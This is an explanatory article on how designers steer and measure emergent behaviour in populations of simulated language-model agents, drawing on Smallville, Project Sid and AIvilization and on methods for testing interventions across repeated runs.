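# Steering and emergent behaviour in populations of simulated language-model agents

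## Simulated societies and what it means to steer one

A simulated society is a computer program in which many artificial characters, called agents, share one world and affect one another. The agents in one world are its population. Social scientists have built such programs for decades, and since 2023 researchers have also built versions in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates the agents' decisions. The program sends the model a description of who the agent is, what it remembers and what is around it, and the model's reply determines what the agent does next.

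The best-known early example of a simulated society is a town named Smallville. A user supplied the idea of a Valentine's Day party, then agents invited one another and several turned up at the right time. Establishing how far builders can choose what happens in such a population is harder than this example suggests, because two runs of the same town from the same settings can turn out differently.

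### Simple rules, unplanned patterns

An agent-based model simulates many individuals that follow rules and whose interactions produce the overall pattern. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts of such a model: agents with their own attributes and ways of deciding, an environment, and the interactions that link agents to the environment and to each other.

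The classic case comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how neighbourhoods segregate around 1970. Agents of two colours occupy squares on a grid, and each agent moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. In *Segregation*, a version included with the modelling software NetLogo, this minimum can be set at 30%. The program places the colours at random, so at first an average of about 50% of an agent's neighbours share its colour. Some agents fall below the minimum by chance and move. Each move changes the mix in the place the agent left and the place it reached, which pushes other agents below the minimum, and they move too. In the end, an average of about 70% of an agent's neighbours share its colour.

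Nothing in the program specifies 70%. Emergent behaviour is a population-wide pattern that no one wrote into any single agent, and Schelling's clusters are a clear example. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, add that once a global pattern forms, it constrains the individuals who produced it, as a cluster constrains anyone living at its edge.

The average share of like neighbours is a macro pattern, meaning a measurable property of the whole population. A designer can try to alter it by changing the 30% or the number of empty squares, and any such change is an intervention. The result may surprise the designer, even though the rule is a known line of code and replaying the program with the same random numbers reproduces the same history.

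### When a language model makes the decision

Hand-written rules are easy to inspect but represent people poorly. Hoshino and colleagues note that researchers had to specify behaviour in advance, usually as if-then rules, which left little room for emotion, context or conversation. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*, agents that run on language models can gossip, persuade, misunderstand and negotiate in plain language. But the designer no longer knows the rule they follow. If a Schelling agent is told "you would like some neighbours of your own kind", it still has a threshold, but no one can look it up because it was set by the model's training, and a different wording may shift it.

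In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the ordinary rule with a language model for one agent in a grid of roughly 320. That agent's persona, the text that tells the model who the agent is, assigned it to a team that likes blue or one that likes red. Its neighbours described themselves with the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". For each neighbour, the model requested one of two functions, which added to a count of either similar or different neighbours. Ordinary code ran the functions, calculated the share of similar neighbours and moved the agent if that share was too low.

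The two smallest of the four models that Blando and colleagues tried failed even at this small task. Under the red persona, both classed a neighbour as similar even though it praised the sky and dismissed fire. The two larger models passed every check. They then ran the whole simulation 20 times with the language-model agent and 20 times without it. The share of satisfied agents rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 in both versions, with no statistical difference between them. This is weak evidence that replacing one agent with a language model is harmless, because one agent in 320 can directly move the share by only about a third of a percentage point, and they accepted estimates with confidence intervals up to ten percentage points wide.

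A fuller agent works the same way. A surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, assembles a prompt from the persona, the agent's situation and entries from its persistent memory. This memory is a record of experiences that outlasts any single call to the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The harness then translates the reply into an action that the world allows, such as walking to the café, and saves a record that may be included in later prompts.

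The picking step is the main reason one prompt can lead to different actions. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random draw, with a setting called temperature controlling how random it is. If "café" has a probability of 0.6 and "home" 0.4, the same agent in the same situation will stay home four times out of ten. At temperature zero the software should always take the most likely token, yet commercial services still give varying answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes this to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together. This alters the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical differences have little effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a considerable effect on those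 between 0.2 and 0.8, so they are most likely to affect an agent whose options are close in probability.

Much of this variation is harmless. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts to gpt-4o-mini and found that the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of repeats at temperature zero and nearly 100% at 0.7. The figures are rough, because the paper describes its models inconsistently, and they count any change of wording. "Count me in" and "I'd love to come" would count as different answers, though both accept the invitation. But when an agent's action changes, the change can spread. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a small variation in one agent may alter the course of an entire open-ended simulation. A run, one complete execution of a simulation, is therefore a single sample of what the settings can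 produce.

Language models add a further complication because their training text already contains a great deal about societies. In Project Sid, a simulation set in the video game Minecraft, agents took up roles as farmers, miners and guards and followed collectively adopted rules on taxation. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that the training text describes many such roles, so the agents may have retrieved the pattern instead of creating it. This matters for steering because a retrieved pattern may appear whether or not anyone intervenes, and an intervention may only cue it.

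### Standing in for people, and studying AI agents themselves

Researchers build many of these simulations to learn about people. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) presents a platform on which language-model agents replace the human participants in social-science experiments. This lets researchers try things that would be unethical or impractical with people. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a simulation in which labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers reduced the spread of misinformation, while encouraging comments did not significantly reduce it. They would treat such results as hypotheses to test in the field, because it is doubtful how well they transfer to people.

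Control matters in this work because the intervention is the policy being tested. If the fall in misinformation came from chance or an accident of prompt wording, the simulation gives a social network no evidence about the effect of labels.

Other researchers study populations of AI agents for their own sake. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue for observing what agents do in context and testing explanations by intervening, much as scientists study animals and people. Hoshino and colleagues study these populations because people are starting to delegate negotiation and trade to AI agents, which then deal with one another. The agents in such a market don't simulate humans, and the outcomes are real. Whoever sets up the market needs to know whether its rules will keep the agents' behaviour acceptable.

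The same result can be a problem for one purpose and useful for the other. Hoshino and colleagues tested matching mechanisms, which use ranked lists of preferences to assign, for example, pupils to schools. Under two of these mechanisms, the agents reported their preferences truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments. That is a defect if a researcher wants stand-ins for families choosing schools, but it also means that a mechanism under which people often misreport their preferences may work better in a market of AI delegates.

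### A working test of control

For either purpose, a claim of control needs the same comparison. Name a macro pattern Y. Run the simulation many times with the intervention and many times without it, keeping everything else the same, and compute

E[Y | intervention] − E[Y | none]

where E stands for the average over runs. Then ask whether the difference is large against the variation between repeated runs. A designer has some control over Y if the intervention moves it in the intended direction by more than chance would.

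Measuring the effect of an intervention requires runs without it. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave half of a network's best-connected agents the opinion that the Earth is flat and left the other half neutral. The population still moved towards disagreement with that claim. By a before-and-after comparison, the planted opinion failed, but it may have slowed a movement that would otherwise have gone further. Only a comparison between starting conditions can show whether it did. In longer runs that combined three topics with three ways of planting opinions, Guan and colleagues found that the point where opinion settled depended on both the topic and the way opinions were planted.

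This example, including its numbers, is invented to show the arithmetic. A town has 100 agents and a broken bridge. The designer tells the agents, "The town should find a way to repair its bridge." This is a macro-level directive, an instruction that states an aim for the whole population and leaves the agents to work out what to do. Y is the percentage of agents who have paid into a repair fund by day 10.

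| Condition | Y in each of ten runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No directive | 22, 31, 27, 35, 24, 29, 38, 26, 33, 25 | 29 | 5.2 |
| Directive | 41, 36, 48, 33, 45, 39, 52, 37, 44, 35 | 41 | 6.1 |

The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical error in a difference estimated from this many runs, is √(5.2²/10 + 6.1²/10), or about 2.5 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 17 points, well above zero. If the designer had done only one run of each kind, the results could have been 38% without the directive and 33% with it, and the directive would have seemed to backfire.

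The directive also leaves a wide spread, from 33 to 52. A researcher estimating a policy's effect can accept this because they care about the average. The operator of a working population of AI agents has only one run, so control over the average gives them less assurance.

Variation between runs depends heavily on the number of agents. If 100 agents each independently had a 29% chance of paying, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 points from chance alone, and it can be well above that if agents copy one another. In the billion-agent simulation, Guan and colleagues found that the standard deviation across five runs never exceeded 0.006% of the mean. In five runs with a million agents, where a live language model handled half of the interactions, the maximum was 0.34%. They attribute the increase to randomness in the language model, but the smaller population could account for much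 of it. If agents chose independently, relative variation would be about 32 times as large with a thousandth as many agents, and the observed variation was roughly 40 to 55 times as large.

A difference in Y does not show how the intervention worked or why it failed. Explaining that also requires checking whether the instruction reaches the agents, whether it keeps its meaning, and whether its effect lasts.

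An instruction's reach can be measured from the logs, because it affects a decision only if its text, or some trace of it in memory or in another agent's words, is in the prompt for that decision. In the invented town, the instruction might appear in 90% of logged prompts on day 1 and 40% on day 10, after newer memories have displaced it.

Agents can misinterpret text even when it reaches them intact. The small models that Blando and colleagues tested were given the red persona and still counted an admirer of the sky as similar. In a simulated town, agents also retell what they hear, so "repair the bridge" may reach the last agent as "meet at the bridge".

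Testing whether the effect lasts requires a later measurement. If the averages on day 30 were 31% with the directive and 29% without it, with the same standard error, the data would no longer show any effect, although a designer who had measured only on day 10 would have reported success.

The test also needs a sensible choice of directive and Y. If the designer had told each agent to pay five coins, a high Y would have shown that each agent obeys, but it would have been little evidence about steering a pattern that the agents produce among themselves.

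### From 25 agents to a billion

Populations have grown quickly since Smallville. Van Duijn and colleagues give the sizes of the first four systems below, and Guan and colleagues give the size of the last.

- 2023: Generative Agents, the system behind Smallville, with 25 agents.
- 2024: Project Sid, with up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft.
- 2024: OASIS, a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit, built for up to one million agents.
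- 2025: AgentSociety, with more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city.
- 2025: Light Society, with one billion agents.

The reported numbers of agents measure different things. In OASIS, some agents are inactive at any given time, and not every action involves a call to a language model. Light Society reached a billion agents by training a much smaller model to imitate the language model's answers and using the smaller model for most interactions. Those agents shared a pool of 10,000 personal profiles, whereas each of the 25 agents in Smallville had its own persona and memory.

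## The Smallville agents and their two-day test

Smallville has only 25 agents, few enough to trace how a designer's words in one character's prompt affect the behaviour of a group. Park, O'Brien and colleagues built the town for *Generative Agents* (2023) as a simple video game with houses, a college, shops, a park, a bar and a café. One language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, generated every agent's decisions. The harness around the model was new, especially its handling of memory.

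### How an agent stores its experiences

Each agent starts as one paragraph of text. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a helpful pharmacist who lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and saves each phrase as one of John's initial memories.

The program adds new experiences to the same list, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. At each time step, the game server sends an agent descriptions of whatever is within its visual range, and the program saves them as observations. Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, might observe "The refrigerator is empty" and that Maria Lopez is studying chemistry over coffee. Each entry includes its text, when it was created and when it was last retrieved.

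The full stream was too long for the model to read at once, and a summary of it worked poorly. When the prompt summarised everything Isabella had experienced, she answered a question about her passions by talking about collaboration and a clean café. When the prompt contained only relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party.

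### How the program selects memories

The program gives every memory a score and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt, as many as fit:

score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α terms) to 1.

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory.
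- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model supplies when the memory is created. The prompt requests a rating of "poignancy", with brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10. Cleaning a room received a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8.
- Relevance compares the memory with a query about the current situation. The program converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers in which similar meanings point in similar directions, and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

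Before adding the three parts, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This strongly affects recency. A memory unused for a day keeps 89% of its original recency, but after rescaling, the least recently used memory always gets 0 and the most recently used always gets 1, even if their original values were close.

Suppose John comes home, sees Eddy, and has only four memories. The table shows the rescaled values for each memory. The importance and relevance values are made up for this example.

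| John's memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy is composing a piece for his class | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 2.40 |
| Tom dislikes Sam Moore | 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Eddy walks in the garden when he thinks about music | 30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| John is restocking a shelf | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

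The most relevant memory ranks third because the program has not retrieved it for 30 hours. If the prompt had room for only two memories, John would meet his son with local politics in mind. Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so retrieved memories tend to be retrieved again and the others fall in the ranking.

*Learning What to Remember* (2026) criticises this score for its fixed, hand-set weights and improvised importance rating, and notes that the score governs only what an agent retrieves, not what it forgets. Some evidence suggests that the importance ratings are poor. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), eight software engineers controlled agents in Smallville-type simulations and chose among three candidate outputs at each step. On importance, their choice matched GPT-4o's first choice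 only 29.3% of the time, while random picks would match it about a third of the time.

Only one person judged each step, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The engineers also judged whether an output served the agent's goal, which is different from poignancy, since an appointment can be essential to a plan without being moving. Gao and colleagues suggest that bad ratings could make agents forget arrangements, which could keep them from attending a party.

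### Reflections and plans

Observations alone can mislead an agent. When a user told Klaus Mueller, a student, to choose someone to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour whom he often passed but barely knew. To avoid such answers, the program periodically has the model draw broader conclusions, called reflections. It adds up the importance of the latest events and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150, which happened two or three times a day. The procedure has three steps:

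1. The program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and requests the three most salient questions that they could answer.
2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves memories, including earlier reflections.
3. The model writes five insights and cites the memories behind each one. The program saves the insights in the memory stream with links to that evidence.

With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Because reflections can draw on other reflections, the program can build a general statement such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research" from many small events.

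Without a plan, a model that chooses Klaus's action afresh each time may send him to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The program therefore has the model outline the day in five to eight broad parts, then divide these into hour-long blocks and the blocks into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Eddy's afternoon of composing, for example, comes to include a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. Because agents often change their plans, the program fills in the details only for the near future. It also saves plans as memories.

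The prompt for the day's plan contains a summary of the previous day and a description of the agent. To produce the description, the program retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, and the model condenses them. An agent's experiences can therefore change the persona that guides its later decisions.

### From an observation to an action

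Park and colleagues print the prompts for one ordinary encounter. At 4:56 p.m. on 13 February, John is home early and sees Eddy taking a short walk. The program saves the observation in John's memory stream and runs two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. According to the model's summary of the results, Eddy is John's son, is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden when he thinks about music.

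The program then gives the model this summary, John's description, the time and the observation, and prompts it to decide whether John should react. The model responds that John could ask about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that moment and has the model write his opening line. Because this line is a new event for Eddy, the program retrieves Eddy's memories of John before the model writes a reply. The conversation continues until one of them ends it, and the program can later retrieve it as a memory.

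When an action involves movement, the model chooses an area, then a part of that area, and so on down to a spot such as the house garden, and ordinary path-finding code moves the character there. Agents know only the places they have seen, and their knowledge can go out of date. When an agent uses an object, the model supplies the object's new state, so a coffee machine might change from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents can observe the change and store it in their memories.

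### What a user could change

Users of Smallville could intervene in several ways:

- Write the starting paragraph, including the agent's job, relationships and feelings.
- Plant a seed, which is a piece of information or an intention placed in one or a few agents at the start of a run.
- Talk to an agent in a stated role. To a "reporter", John explained that he and his friends had agreed to vote for Sam.
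- Speak as the agent's inner voice, which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as a directive. Told in this way to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and informed his wife and son.
- Change the state of an object. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and remade her breakfast. When her shower leaked, she fetched tools.
- Enter the town as a visitor or take over an existing resident, whom the other agents treat like anyone else.

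Each of these acts on one agent or one spot. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park says, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." Any effect on the population has to spread through what agents see and tell one another. Park and colleagues give one example each of the inner voice and the object changes, and do not report how often either worked.

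### Interviews with single agents

The first evaluation tested whether individual agents were believable. At the end of a two-day run, Park and colleagues asked them 25 questions about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their deeper views of others. Four versions of the program, with access to different parts of the memory stream, answered for the same agent. For comparison, crowdworkers watched a replay of an agent's life, inspected its memories and wrote answers in its voice.

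Each of 100 evaluators saw one question from every category and ranked the five answers by believability. Park and colleagues turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

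Only the differences between TrueSkill ratings are meaningful. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the full architecture would beat the version without any memories in about 93% of direct comparisons and the version without reflections in about 69%. Park and colleagues describe the larger gap as eight standard deviations, but TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as rankings accumulate, so that figure exaggerates how different the answers looked to evaluators.

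All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memories. The crowdworkers were a check on basic competence, and four of them wrote answers so poor that others had to replace them, so the results don't mean that the agents outperformed people in general.

The comparison also doesn't show how the weaker versions would have behaved in their own runs. All four versions answered from experiences that the full architecture had accumulated, because separate runs would have diverged and made the answers hard to compare. Believability also doesn't show that an agent can be controlled, since an agent that ignores an invitation because it is busy may be entirely believable.

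### Two days in the town

In the second evaluation, Park and colleagues let the 25 agents interact for two game days without further intervention. They had set up Isabella to plan a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February, and Sam to run for mayor. At the end, they asked every agent about the party and Sam's candidacy, and searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news.

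Knowledge of the party rose from 1 agent to 13, and knowledge of Sam's candidacy from 1 to 8. None of these agents had made up the information. News of the party may have spread further because its host had a reason to tell people and met many customers at her café, but the difference could also be chance, since there was only one run.

Relationships grew as well. Park and colleagues counted two agents as connected if each knew of the other, and calculated the network's density as

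η = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

where |V| is the number of agents and |E| the number of connected pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so this is an increase from about 50 connected pairs to 222. It is a low bar for a relationship, since knowing of someone can follow from one short chat. Of 453 answers about other agents, six were hallucinated.

Five agents came to the party. Isabella had spent the previous day inviting people and decorating the café with Maria's help. Maria's persona included a crush on Klaus, so she invited him that evening, and both came. The original paper describes the party as the result of a single suggestion from the user, but at least part of the guest list also depended on the crush that the designers had given Maria.

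### Where the party lost its guests

A user who wanted a full café would have been disappointed. Of the 24 agents other than Isabella, 19 stayed away, for different reasons.

| Point in the chain | Agents lost | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except Isabella | – | 24 |
| Never heard about the party | 12 | 12 |
| Heard, but cited a conflict | 3 | 9 |
| Heard and expressed interest, but made no plan to come | 4 | 5 |

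The most common reason agents missed the party was that they never heard about it. The invitation spread only when one agent met another and mentioned it. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tested how much this spread depends on who knows whom. It used another model, DeepSeek, to estimate how likely agents are to pass the invitation on and to attend, then simulated the spread through made-up networks of 25 agents. With about six acquaintances per agent, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended. With four acquaintances, about 7 agents heard, and with ten, about 19 did. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. The result with six acquaintances is close to Smallville's, but this doesn't confirm the simulation, because Smallville's real network is unknown. It does suggest that a designer could considerably change how many agents hear about the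 party by changing who meets whom.

The three agents with conflicts had received the invitation and rejected it. Rajiv, a painter, said he was focusing on an upcoming show. For a simulation of people this may count as a success, because he acted according to his persona instead of following someone else's plan. These explanations should be treated with caution, though, because the model produced them in reply to an interviewer and can generate a plausible excuse whether or not it affected the earlier decision.

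Park and colleagues do not explain why the four interested agents made no plan to attend the party, but the architecture suggests a cause. Asking an agent about the party tends to retrieve the invitation from its memory, but the prompt for the day's plan includes no query about the party. Unless the invitation was in the summary of the previous day or in the agent's description, the model would have planned the day without the party.

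A host's intention to hold a party can be stored much more securely than a guest's memory of the invitation. *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (2024) uses the same framework and writes the party, with a target of at least five guests, into a field of Isabella's persona named "currently". Because the goal is part of her persona, it appears in her prompts for planning and conversation. Her guests have only a memory of the invitation, which competes with all their other memories for retrieval. Putting the invitation in the guests' "currently" field would test this explanation, but it would also mean instructing each guest directly.

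The original experiment provides limited evidence of control because it included one run with the seed and none without it. The seed almost certainly caused the gathering, since several agents would be unlikely to show up for a party Isabella had never planned. But one run isn't enough to tell how many guests such a seed usually attracts. The run cost thousands of dollars and took several days, which discouraged repetition.

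*Infected Smallville* (2025), a later study, repeated the test. It ran the town three times as usual and three times with news of swine flu, and counted visitors to the café during the party. The café averaged 7.33 visitors without the threat and 1.33 with it. In two of the three runs with the threat, Isabella postponed the party. In one of those, two agents visited the café anyway, so the count can include visitors who did not come for the party. The fall is still large for such a small study, and it came from news that competed with the planted intention.

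### What went wrong

Some errors came from memory retrieval. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy, but he told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved the memory of what he would do at the party without the memory of the party itself.

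Agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist in the model's training text. These additions matter for steering because listeners store them the same way as the original message.

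Agents also made mistakes about places. As they learned about more locations, some began to have lunch at the bar, which the designers had meant for evenings. A few entered shops after closing time. Some walked into an occupied dorm bathroom, because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people and the description didn't say that this one held only one. Park and colleagues suggest renaming it a "one-person bathroom". The new name would steer every agent that reads the description, without instructing any of them directly.

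The agents were also too polite and cooperative, which Park and colleagues suspect came from instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversation by telling him it had been good talking to him. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely refused a suggestion. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

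This change probably comes from how the program rebuilds an agent's description. Each conversation about Shakespeare adds to Isabella's memories, which the program uses to summarise who she is. Something she agreed to out of politeness can therefore be recorded as an interest and then become part of her persona. Her willingness to agree probably helped the party too, since agreeable agents readily accept invitations. Later work has examined how such agreeableness affects the variety of whole populations.

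### Changing what agents remember most

A designer can also steer agents without telling them anything, by changing which memories reach the prompt. In the retrieval score from Smallville, an insult and a compliment rank equally if they are equally recent, important and relevant. People tend to remember the insult better. Van Duijn and colleagues turn this difference into a classroom experiment with three agents in a café. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard is their moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve uses the original score. Dolores has a fourth term, for emotional valence, meaning how good or bad an experience was:

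score = α_rec · R + α_rel · L + α_imp · I + α_val · V

All the weights are again 1. R, L and I are recency, relevance and importance. V is the strength of the emotion on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. If a compliment and a criticism from Bernard both have an emotional strength of 0.8 and score the same on R, L and I, they tie for Maeve. For Dolores, V adds 0.8 to the compliment's score and 1.2 to the criticism's, so the criticism enters her prompt first. The compliment would need 0.4 more points from R, L and I to tie.

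Van Duijn and colleagues report that such a change produces measurable shifts in behaviour over time, but they give no figures for the difference between Dolores and Maeve. Any difference would also be hard to interpret, because the new term raises positive memories above neutral ones as well, so it changes the weight of emotion in general along with the balance between good and bad. Van Duijn and colleagues also say that the program gives negative memories higher importance when it stores them. These importance scores count towards the threshold of 150 that triggers reflection, so reflections would come sooner.

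The two baristas also work in the same café. If Dolores becomes withdrawn, Maeve's working conditions change too, and she is no longer an untouched comparison. Repeated runs in which neither barista has the new term would help, as would runs in which Maeve has it and Dolores does not. The valence scores used to measure the outcome also need checking, because a language model assigns them.

*Sentipolis* (2026) reports a population-wide effect from a related change. Its agents carry an emotional state from one encounter to the next and store memories with emotional tags. They formed reciprocal relationships and a stable community structure that did not appear with the original Smallville architecture. Because the new design adds both the lasting emotional state and the tags, the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from memory.

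## Giving agents goals and commands

Half of the agents in Smallville missed the party because they never received the invitation. A designer can avoid this problem by putting the same goal in every agent's prompt, but the agents must still act on it. The model must turn a goal such as "create an artistic village" into something one agent can do in the next minute, the simulated world must allow that action, and the agent must keep pursuing the goal when its situation changes.

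### One goal for a whole village

The simplest test of a shared goal comes from *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the developer Altera on its Minecraft simulations. Each village had 30 agents and ran for 20 minutes, with three runs for each kind of village. All the agents had the same two traits: they preferred to work alone, and they let others know what they were doing. They also had the same memories of where to find farmland, ore, animals and trees. The villages differed only in their community goal. Every version began with surviving alongside the other players, and then came one of three aims:

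- Normal: create an efficient village community.
- Martial: create a military society with advanced technology and strong defences.
- Artistic: create a village with thriving culture, architecture and art.

The community goal is a macro-level directive because it doesn't assign individual agents roles such as guard or painter. Every five to ten seconds, the program builds a prompt from the community goal, the agent's traits, summaries of what the other agents are doing and the agent's current subgoal. The model replies with one sentence that either repeats the current subgoal or gives a new one. A typical reply is "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." The model receives this subgoal as input when it generates the agent's next intention, and another step translates the intention into Minecraft actions such as gathering seeds.

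After each run, GPT-4o labelled every agent's subgoals with roles, one for each set of five. The normal villages had farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept one role for long stretches. Only the martial villages had scouts and strategists, and only the artistic villages had curators and collectors.

The shared goal therefore changed a macro pattern, the mix of roles, in a direction that fits the goal's wording. It is less clear how much the goal changed what the agents did. GPT-4o inferred the roles from subgoals, which the model had written with the community goal in its prompt. Altera concedes that some subgoals fit more than one role. For example, one agent collected rare resources "to enhance the village's museum collection", and GPT-4o labelled it an explorer, though curator would also have fitted. Since curators are one of the roles that set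 the artistic villages apart, part of the difference may be in how the subgoals were worded rather than in what the agents did.

Altera's action counts are firmer evidence that roles affected behaviour. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences, while agents in other roles rarely did the same things. But these counts don't compare martial villages with artistic ones.

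Some of the organisation also came from the prompt, which told the model to keep the current subgoal unless the agent had none or had accomplished it. This favours stable roles. The prompt also said, in capitals, that the agent could not build and must not choose to be a builder. Yet "builder" appears among the roles in the action counts, either because some agents chose it anyway or because GPT-4o misclassified their subgoals.

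Van Duijn and colleagues' caution about retrieved patterns applies with some force here, because almost any text about armies would suggest scouts and strategists. A designer who just wants a military village may not care whether the agents invented these roles or retrieved them. The difference would matter for a goal with no familiar template, but none of these villages had such a goal.

### Choosing what reaches a decision

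The goal alone did not produce a division of labour. When Altera removed the module that tracks other agents, the agents in a normal village stopped specialising and took on similar roles that kept changing. This makes sense because 30 agents with the same traits and goal will tend to get similar answers from the model. But an agent whose prompt shows that others are already farming has a reason to go mining instead.

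The module belongs to an architecture called PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. PIANO runs ten modules in parallel, including memory, speech, goal generation and social awareness, which all read and write one shared record of the agent's state. This lets an agent react quickly while slower planning continues, but it also means that modules can contradict each other. In Altera's example, an agent called Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Her speech module produces the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

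PIANO's remedy is a central module, the cognitive controller, which alone makes high-level decisions. The controller passes each decision to the other modules, so that what Abby says depends on what she is about to do. It receives only a selection of the agent's recorded state, through what Altera calls a bottleneck. Designers control that selection, and Altera suggests they could make an agent highly sociable by ensuring that social information always gets through.

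This intervention differs from a goal because it changes what an agent takes into account but not its aims. Two smaller experiments suggest that social information alters decisions. In one, a chef with little food gave more of it to the characters he inferred liked him. In the other, 50 agents lived together for four hours, and Altera compared how likeable each agent's traits were with how much the others had come to like it. For each extra point of likeability in the traits, the others' opinion rose by 0.37 points with the social modules and by 0.16 without them. These tests switched whole modules on or off, so they do not show whether a designer can set sociability to a chosen level.

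### Three ways to steer a running agent

Altera fixed its community goals before the villages started. Changing an agent's course while a simulation runs is a separate problem. Earlier work paid it relatively little attention, according to *WhatIf* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring policies with simulated agents. The largest study of it is *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its platform opened to the public in late August 2025 and has hosted tens of thousands of agents, which eat, sleep, study, work and trade in an economy the designers built. Human users create the agents and can message them at any time.

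Each agent has two memories. Short-term memory lists recent actions that succeeded or failed, with reasons. For example, one entry records that the agent could not craft copper ingots because it had copper ore but no wood. Long-term memory contains the agent's main goal, its relationships and a profile, a persona that the model keeps rewriting. The profile has fields for beliefs, values, personality, mood, habits and a diary. A user's message enters these memories through one of three channels.

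| Channel | Example | What it sets off | Where it enters memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal | Grow rich and get an education | The full planner | Long-term memory, as the main goal |
| Short command | Buy fish | A small planner and a feasibility check | Short-term memory, with the outcome; repeated experience may later alter the profile |
| Chat | A remark about a friend | A conversation and later reflection, but no direct action | Social memory and the diary, and perhaps later the profile |

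A long-term goal takes the longest route to an act:

1. The planner splits the goal into parallel branches, such as personal development, production, trade and social life.
2. It divides each branch into smaller tasks and ranks them by the agent's energy, money and profile and by current prices.
3. It writes a list of concrete actions for the chosen tasks and merges the lists from different branches, which compete for the same time and money.
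4. A component called the action simulator plays the list through against the rules of the world and finds the first step that would fail. It then tries a cheap repair, such as adding a meal or a night's sleep, buying less, or obtaining a missing ingredient.
5. If cheap repairs don't work, the program looks for an alternative in short-term memory. After repeated failures, it runs the whole planner again.

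The planner starts from the stored goal, so the goal, unlike the party invitation in Smallville, doesn't have to compete for a place in the prompt. The program also repeats step 1 only after a major change in circumstances, so one message can guide an agent through many rounds of planning.

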